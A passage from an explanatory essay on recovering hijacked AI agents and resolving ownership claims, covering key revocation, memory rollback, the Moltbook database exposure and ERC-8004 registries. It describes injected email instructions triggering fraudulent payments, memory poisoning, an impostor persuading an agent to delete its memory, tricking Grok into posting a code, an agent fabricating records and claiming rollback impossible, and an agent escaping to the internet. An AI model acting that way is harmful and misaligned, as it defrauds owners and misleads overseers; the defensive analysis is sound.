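Ending the program first would stop the agent but could erase its working context, which may be the only record of why it made the payment. She should therefore cut off its tools, save a copy of the context, and then end the program. If she can't do this quickly, stopping the harm matters more than keeping the evidence. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also advises stopping ongoing harm first and choosing measures that are easy to reverse. It suggests disabling an agent's tools or making them read-only. Read-only access would still let a hijacked agent read the owner's mail, so turning the tools off is safer here.

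#### Canceling keys and holding actions

Next she cancels the agent's keys, because a thief who has copied them can use them even when the agent is stopped. The security company Reco advises canceling the credential first, since this is usually the fastest and most precise option. Disabling the whole app connection affects everyone who uses it. She should then check that the old keys no longer work, because saved sessions and refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens, can survive an incomplete cancellation.

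How quickly canceling a key takes effect depends on how often each service checks it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a service that checks permissions only when an agent starts may keep relying on an outdated approval, and they recommend checking every request. If a service accepts each token for an hour without rechecking it, a thief could keep using one for up to an hour after the owner cancels it. The thief would have 30 minutes on average if the owner canceled at a random point in the token's life. Five-minute tokens would cut the maximum to five minutes.

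She also pauses everything the agent has scheduled. Zenity's *AI Incident Response*, a guide from another security company, says that ending a session may not be enough when an agent has queued actions, shared credentials or persistent memory. Her queue might contain Friday's wages as well as another fraudulent payment, so she checks each action instead of deleting them all, and releases the wages herself. Holding an agent's external actions for review is also useful before anything goes wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which this reduced irreversible mistakes.

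#### Checking the owner and the agent

Before lifting the freeze or issuing new keys, the provider has to confirm that the request comes from the owner, using a channel the agent can't reach. An emailed link won't work because the agent reads her email. A texted code may not work either if her messages also appear on the laptop where the agent runs. A passkey on her phone that requires her fingerprint would work, and so would a printed code that she has never photographed or typed into a file.

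If the owner passes this check, she doesn't need a waiting period, because she never lost the account. If an impostor had also taken the account and she had little other proof, the waiting period would start at this point, and the agent would stay frozen until it ended.

She can now take her time investigating. She shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what happened. AI Investigations describes an agent that made up records and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. Records from the bank and the mail server, and the logs from each tool, are better evidence, as long as the agent couldn't change them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any log deletion.

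She uses the logs to find an email from 12 days ago that gave false bank details for a supplier. She quarantines the email and restores the agent's memory from the day before it arrived, then adds back only the later notes she can confirm herself. If no clean checkpoint existed, she would have to search for copies of the instruction as well as the original.

The agent's provider might be able to help with that search. *Hidden in Memory* describes probes trained to read a model's internal activity. Given one example with injected content and one without, the best probes picked out the injected one 93% to 99% of the time. Probes trained on one model were less accurate on another. A shop owner usually can't see inside the model, so only the provider could run such a test.

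#### Restoring the agent's powers

The owner should clean the agent before issuing its new keys. Each agent should have its own keys, so that she can cancel one agent's keys without stopping the others or leaving a shared key in use. For payments and other sensitive actions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that a system issues only when the agent needs them.

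The agent should get its powers back gradually. *SafeHarness* reduces an agent's privileges after an attack and restores them one level at a time after a run of safe actions, such as five. That prevents a single attack from crippling the agent permanently, but five actions are a weak test for a planted memory. In the test that began with a crowded memory, the two worst-affected systems led to malicious actions in about 5% of later tasks. If an agent misbehaved in 5% of its tasks at random, it would have a 77% chance of completing five in a row without a problem:

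0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

The owner would need to watch 59 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one malicious action. Even that wouldn't help if the instruction applied only to a rare event, such as the annual tax payment.

It makes more sense to restore the agent's permissions in stages, starting with those that could do the least harm. For the first few days, the agent could read mail and write drafts for the owner to approve. It could then make small payments to suppliers she already uses. She might permanently keep for herself the power to add new payees, since she rarely needs to do that and a mistake could be expensive.

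| Step | When to take it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze every tool | Within seconds | The agent may still be causing harm |
| Cancel keys and sessions | Immediately, followed by a check | A thief can use copied keys while the agent is frozen |
| Hold queued actions | Immediately | A planted payment may be due soon |
| Verify the owner | Before lifting the freeze or issuing keys | Otherwise an attacker could ask for the agent back |
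| Inspect or roll back memory | Over hours or days | A quick search may miss copies |
| Issue new keys | After cleaning the agent | A contaminated agent would misuse them |
| Restore permissions | Over days or weeks, starting with the safest | A planted instruction may rarely show itself |

### Where the comparison with accounts fails

The waiting period may be the most expensive part of recovering a hijacked agent if the agent keeps running. An agent that sends an attacker $20 every ten minutes, for example, would make 288 payments, worth $5,760, during a 48-hour wait. The recovery wait for an account with an agent should therefore begin with freezing the agent, at least if there is some evidence of a hijacking.

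Providers can build systems that stop a model quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of models in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to stop them. Output also stops if the control system goes down. At the rate above, the hijacked agent would make at most one more payment in 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that had reached the internet from a training environment. In two and a half hours, the shop owner's agent would make 15 payments. Halting a model also doesn't stop a thief who has copied its keys from using them on another computer.

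#### Warnings that the agent can read

A hijacked agent that manages the owner's mail may see a recovery warning before she does. It could delete the message or use the link in it to reject her recovery request. In the earlier example, where a thief had her phone, her request had a 22% chance of surviving a three-day wait. With an agent checking the mailbox every minute, it would have almost no chance.

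Even an agent that nobody has hijacked might archive a security warning before the owner sees it, if its job is to clear routine messages. A provider can reduce the risk from both hijacked and unhijacked agents by sending warnings to a device the agent can't use, and by requiring a passkey or fingerprint to approve or deny a recovery.

Activity on a signed-in device cancels a recovery request at Apple, so the agent's ordinary work might also count as an objection. If the shop owner's agent checked her calendar every hour from a Mac at home, the checks could cancel her request even though she was locked out and hadn't touched the computer. This is an inference from Apple's rule, not a documented incident. The same checks could protect her if an impostor filed the request while she was in the hospital.

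Providers could avoid confusing agents with their owners by giving each agent its own identity and not treating its activity as the owner's. An agent could still alert its owner to a suspicious recovery claim, but only the owner could stop the claim.

#### Harm from stopping halfway

Freezing an email account leaves the messages where they are, but an agent may be frozen partway through a task that is worse half done than finished or never started. If the shop owner's agent is moving her website and stops after deleting the old copy but before publishing the new one, her shop goes offline.

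Restarting the agent can cause further damage. If it stopped just after asking the bank to make a payment, it may have no record of whether the money went out. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trying again is safe only if there is evidence that the action didn't happen, repeating it has no further effect, or the service will recognize the duplicate. The owner should check each unfinished action with the bank or web host before restarting the agent.

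This raises the cost of a mistaken freeze. If that cost is $500 instead of the $50 in the earlier example, the chance of hijacking needed to justify a freeze rises from 2.4% to 20%. But an agent may do more damage than a person using a stolen account. If a correct freeze prevents $10,000 of damage instead of $2,000, the threshold falls to about 4.8%.

Developers can make a freeze less disruptive by breaking long jobs into steps that are safe to interrupt. For example, the agent could publish the new website before deleting the old one. The owner could then stop the agent on a fairly weak suspicion without taking her shop offline.

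## False claims to own a deployed AI agent

The shop owner could get her agent back because nobody else claimed it. Suppose the web designer who set it up for her writes to the company that hosts it, says he has lost his password, and asks for control. He chose the agent's tools, wrote its instructions and registered it under his own email address, but she has paid the bills for a year. The company has to decide what makes someone an agent's owner before it can tell whether his claim is false.

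*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's owner as the person who first configures it, has administrative control over the system it runs on, and keeps the authority to change or revoke its permissions. Usually one person does all of this. Here the designer configured the agent, and both parties may have an administrator's password. A thief could also control the agent with that password but would have no authority over it. Ownership therefore depends on which party has the authority, which they may have settled in a contract or never discussed.

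### What each proof is worth

The table lists common proofs of ownership, what a false claimant would need to fake each one, and what an owner who has lost that proof could still offer.

| Proof | What a false claimant would need | What an owner who lost it could still show |
|---|---|---|
| Account on the agent's platform | The owner's credentials, or a successful false recovery claim | A saved recovery code, a familiar device, payment records |
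| API key, a secret string that lets software use a service | A copy from a file, message or database | Access to the account that issued the key |
| Signing key or cryptocurrency wallet | A copy of the key | Guardians' approval, if the wallet's program accepts it |
| Public post containing a code | The code, and a way to get it posted from the right account | The original post, and continued control of the account that made it |
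| Control of a web domain | Access to the account that manages the domain, or a chance to register it after it expires | Invoices and earlier correspondence with the domain company |
| Billing and hosting records | Copies of the invoices | Bank statements that match the payments |

An API key is especially weak proof of ownership because it exists to let programs act without the owner. The shop owner's bookkeeping software and the designer's testing tools might each need one. Control of the account that can cancel the key is better evidence.

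Old records are useful evidence of ownership because a recent intruder can't create them. Someone who broke in last week may have every current password, but they didn't pay last year's hosting bills from their own bank account. The intruder may have found the invoices in the owner's mailbox, so the host should also ask for the matching bank statement. Payment alone doesn't prove ownership, since a contractor may pay for hosting and charge the client later.

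A false claimant would find it harder to match several kinds of evidence than one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, software version, wallet powers, permitted tasks and past behavior, rather than consist only of a name or wallet address.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and had people claim their agents by posting publicly. Simon Willison, a programmer, wrote that a person gave their agent Moltbook's instructions, the agent signed up and sent back a claim link, and the person posted on X to verify ownership. According to documentation from HOL, which offers software for registering agents, a successful registration returned an API key, the claim link and a code to include in the post.

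The security company Wiz found a way around this within minutes. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the website's public code contained a database key, and that Moltbook had not set rules to limit what the key could do. Anyone could therefore read and change the whole database. It held 1.5 million API keys for agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other services. The 1.5 million agents belonged to 17,000 people, about 88 each.

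Each agent's record included its API key, claim token and verification code. Anyone with the API key could post and send messages as the agent. The claim token and verification code might also have let a stranger claim an agent before its owner did, though Wiz doesn't report testing this. Its researchers did edit a live post to show that they could.

Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on January 31. Moltbook secured the tables of agents and owners at 23:29, blocked outsiders from editing posts at 00:44 on February 1, and closed the last exposed tables at 01:00. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media covered it in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*.

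Closing the database didn't cancel keys that someone had already copied. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* advised owners to change their agent's key "if that feature becomes available", which suggests that they couldn't do so at the time. An owner who couldn't change the key could still use the agent but couldn't shut out anyone else who had the key. A later copy of Moltbook's instructions, hosted by LM Studio, has owners verify an email address before posting the code, so that they can log in and manage the account with a credential that their agent doesn't need to hold.

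O'Reilly also showed that the public post could be misleading. According to The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, he registered an agent called Grok-1, then tricked xAI's chatbot Grok into posting the verification phrase on X. Moltbook accepted the post as proof, which gave O'Reilly a verified account that appeared to be Grok's, even though he hadn't taken control of Grok.

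Tricking the chatbot into posting a code resembles the attack by Gelernter and colleagues, in which people typed a password reset code into the wrong website. The right account supplied the code, but its owner hadn't agreed to what the code would do. Moltbook could have sent xAI a message explaining the claim and waited a few days before verifying the account. That would have worked only if the message went to a person, because a chatbot that can be tricked into posting a code might also be tricked into approving the claim.

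Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes Meta's Vishal Shah, who valued Moltbook's registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". The database and the Grok account show that the link between agents and owners was weak a few weeks earlier.

Neither incident involved a false recovery claim, in which an impostor persuades a provider to hand over someone else's agent. Both were demonstrations by security researchers, so they don't show how often thieves hijack agents that control cryptocurrency, or how often buyers and sellers fight over an agent on a marketplace. For now, the main reason to worry about false recovery claims for agents is what impostors already do to ordinary accounts, as in the Instagram takeovers.

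### Whether to believe the agent

An experiment by Shapira and colleagues shows that an agent can easily accept the wrong person as its owner. A provider that asks the agent who owns it may therefore get the wrong answer, even if the agent has months of conversations with its owner, which a stranger would find hard to imitate.

Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make several AI agents fail. The agents had memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on their own machines. One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for private information. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel, but Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID didn't match Chris's and refused again.

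The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation or its earlier suspicions from there, and it accepted the researcher as Chris. The researcher told it to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people it had dealt with, and it did. The researcher was also able to change the agent's name and reassign administrative access.

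If a provider had asked Ash afterward who owned it, Ash might well have named the impostor. Each agent stored information about its users in files it could edit, so an intruder could change the agent's answer by changing a file. In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to keep a link in its memory to rules that the researcher could rewrite at any time.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. This would make the display-name trick much harder, but it depends on Discord providing a permanent ID. An agent that also takes orders by email and through other services would need a reliable way to recognize its owner on each of them.

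How much the agent's answer should count depends on whether an impostor could have influenced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claimant is equally likely to be the owner or an impostor, and that the agent correctly names a genuine owner 95% of the time. It names an impostor 5% of the time if they have never had access to it, but 90% of the time if they have. If the agent names the claimant, the chance that they are the owner becomes

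0.95/(0.95 + a)

where a is the chance that it would name an impostor.

| Impostors who have had access to the agent | Value of a | Chance that the claimant is the owner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% |
| Half | 47.5% | 67% |
| All | 90% | 51% |

After a suspected hijacking, the last row is the most realistic, and the agent's answer is almost useless as evidence. It may still help an investigator find better evidence. For example, if the agent reports that its owner bought a year of hosting in March, the provider can check the payment. A copy of the agent's memory from before the dispute is also stronger evidence than its answer, provided neither claimant could have changed the copy.

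An agent's report could also be enough to justify a freeze, even if it isn't enough to justify transferring control of the agent. If an agent reports that two people are giving it orders as its owner, the provider could stop the agent's payments while someone investigates.

### What registries do when a key is lost

*ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for listing agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Each agent gets a token, a unique digital record that people can transfer or sell. Under the standard, the token's owner also owns the agent and can transfer it or let others manage it.

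Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* explains that each agent has two addresses. The owner's address holds the token and can change the agent's public description. The agent's wallet signs its everyday work, and the owner can replace this wallet without giving up the token. The first draft of *ERC-8004*, by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), used one address for both purposes, so anyone who stole the agent's working key could also have changed its registration.

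| Key | If it is lost | If a thief has it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's wallet key | The owner authorizes a new wallet | The owner authorizes a new wallet, and the registry stops recognizing the old one |
| The owner's key | Nobody can update the registration or transfer the token | The thief can transfer the token to another address |

The specification has no recovery procedure for the owner's key. If the owner loses it, the agent may keep running and signing with its own wallet, but the owner can't replace that wallet if someone later steals it. An owner could prepare for this by keeping the token in a smart-contract wallet with guardians, who could install a new key while the token stayed at the same address.

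A thief who transfers the token also gets the agent's reputation, because reviews stay with the token. The registry clears the agent's wallet on every transfer, so the new owner has to authorize one before the agent can sign again. Clearing the wallet protects an honest buyer from the seller's old key but would only briefly slow a thief. Other people can see the transfer in the blockchain's public history, though it looks the same as a sale.

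The registry may also name someone other than the person who runs the agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. An account associated with the platform Nookplot had received 6,975 tokens and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Another platform, Olas, kept 605 tokens in a shared contract. If a customer of a platform that holds tokens this way claimed an agent, the registry alone couldn't confirm the claim, and the decision would depend on the platform's own records.

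Most registrations had no working agent whose ownership could be disputed. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. Someone registering an agent can also claim in its file that it is the same agent as one on another blockchain. The registry doesn't verify this, so an impostor could register a lookalike and link it to the original. Reviews wouldn't expose the impostor either, because the median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains, according to Xiong and colleagues.

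In the developers' forum thread *ERC-8004*, one participant complains that an agent's financial identity can be tied to the signing key of a custodian, a company that holds assets for others. Another replies with a draft standard, ERC-8226, in which a verified person or company gives an agent limited powers with a spending cap and an end date. If the owner loses the key, those powers eventually expire, which limits the damage but leaves open who may renew them.

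#### NIST and the OpenID Foundation

NIST began with companies, which can usually ask an administrator to replace a lost key. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) seek public comment on how to link an agent's identity to a person's and how to issue, update and revoke its keys, but they don't set rules. Their proposed project postpones work on agents that come from untrusted outside sources, are run by individuals or serve the public, so the shop owner can't expect much help from it yet.

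The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of the comments and is still accepting more.

The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in across websites, wants every agent's actions to be traceable to an accountable person or organization. Its *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) describes most current arrangements as makeshift, with access lists that people update by hand, unsigned credentials and no clear chain of accountability. A verifiable record of who authorized an agent would help an owner who had lost the key, as long as the record was stored separately from the key. The foundation's summary doesn't describe how that owner would get a new key.

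Such a record would also help when an owner denies responsibility for what an agent did, which *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists as a threat. An owner whose agent has defrauded a customer might claim to have lost the key months earlier. If providers recorded the time of every lost-key report, the owner couldn't invent one after the fraud.

### When more than one person has a claim

A waiting period can reveal that someone objects to a claim, but not who is right. An objection is usually enough to stop a stranger, who has no other evidence. The cases below are harder because both sides may have real credentials, or the owner may be unable to answer.

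| Situation | What a waiting period does | What settles the case |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has lost a key and nobody else claims the agent | Usually settles it | An unopposed claim, with some supporting evidence |
| A departed employee built the agent | Gives the other side time to object | Employment terms, work records and a person to judge them |
| A contractor and a client both have keys | Produces a deadlock | Their contract and payment records |
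| A seller kept a copy | Nothing, unless the seller files a claim | New keys for the buyer and a record of the sale |
| The owner has died | May reward whoever claims first | Proof of death and of legal authority over the estate |

Suppose an employee builds an agent at work, registers it with a personal account and then leaves the company. If the company claims the agent, the former employee can object. The roles would be reversed if the employee had registered it with a company account. In either case, the objection doesn't show whether the employee built the agent as part of the job. A reviewer would have to look at the employment contract, the dates of the work and who paid for it.

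The company can cancel the agent's access to company mailboxes and files on the employee's last day, without first winning the dispute over who owns the agent. Booth and colleagues list a standard called SCIM as one possible way to create, update and revoke agents' identities across many systems. Registering each agent to the company, with two administrators, would prevent much of the problem.

If a contractor and a client both have keys, each can block the other, just as a vault's owner and a thief who has copied both keys can. But software is easy to copy, so a reviewer may not have to give everything to one side. The contractor could keep the reusable code, while the client keeps the customer records and the agent's access to the client's bank. They can't both keep the agent's web address or its token, and the contract may not mention either. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white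 paper for the OpenID Foundation by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, lists agents that act for several users among the problems still to be solved.

A buyer faces a different danger, which is that the seller may have kept the agent's software, memory and API keys and can go on using them without claiming to own it. Under ERC-8004, anyone who checks a signature against the registered wallet will reject the seller's copy after the transfer, but a supplier who checks only an old API key won't notice. The buyer therefore has to replace every key and take over the hosting account and web domain, preferably before paying the full price.

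The seller could also file a recovery claim later. The claim would be convincing because the seller would have years of genuine invoices and the original setup emails, which might look stronger than the buyer's few weeks of records. During a waiting period, the buyer could answer with the bill of sale, which the provider would have to give more weight than the older evidence.

When an owner dies, a business partner or relative could wait out the deadline and take the agent before the executor, the person legally responsible for the estate, knows it exists. The same could happen with an ordinary account, but an agent may also reply to the provider's emails in the owner's name, making the owner seem alive. Once the provider has credible evidence of the death, it should freeze the agent, then ask for a death certificate and proof of the executor's authority.

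The executor could then have the provider release urgent payments, such as staff wages. If an ERC-8004 token is in an ordinary wallet, the registry couldn't move it without the dead owner's key, even under a court order. *The Unfinished Digital Estate*, a draft listed in the OpenID Foundation's *Latest Papers*, addresses the wider problem, covering culture, law and technology after death. An owner can avoid some of these problems by naming an executor and leaving instructions for finding the agent, its hosting account and its keys.
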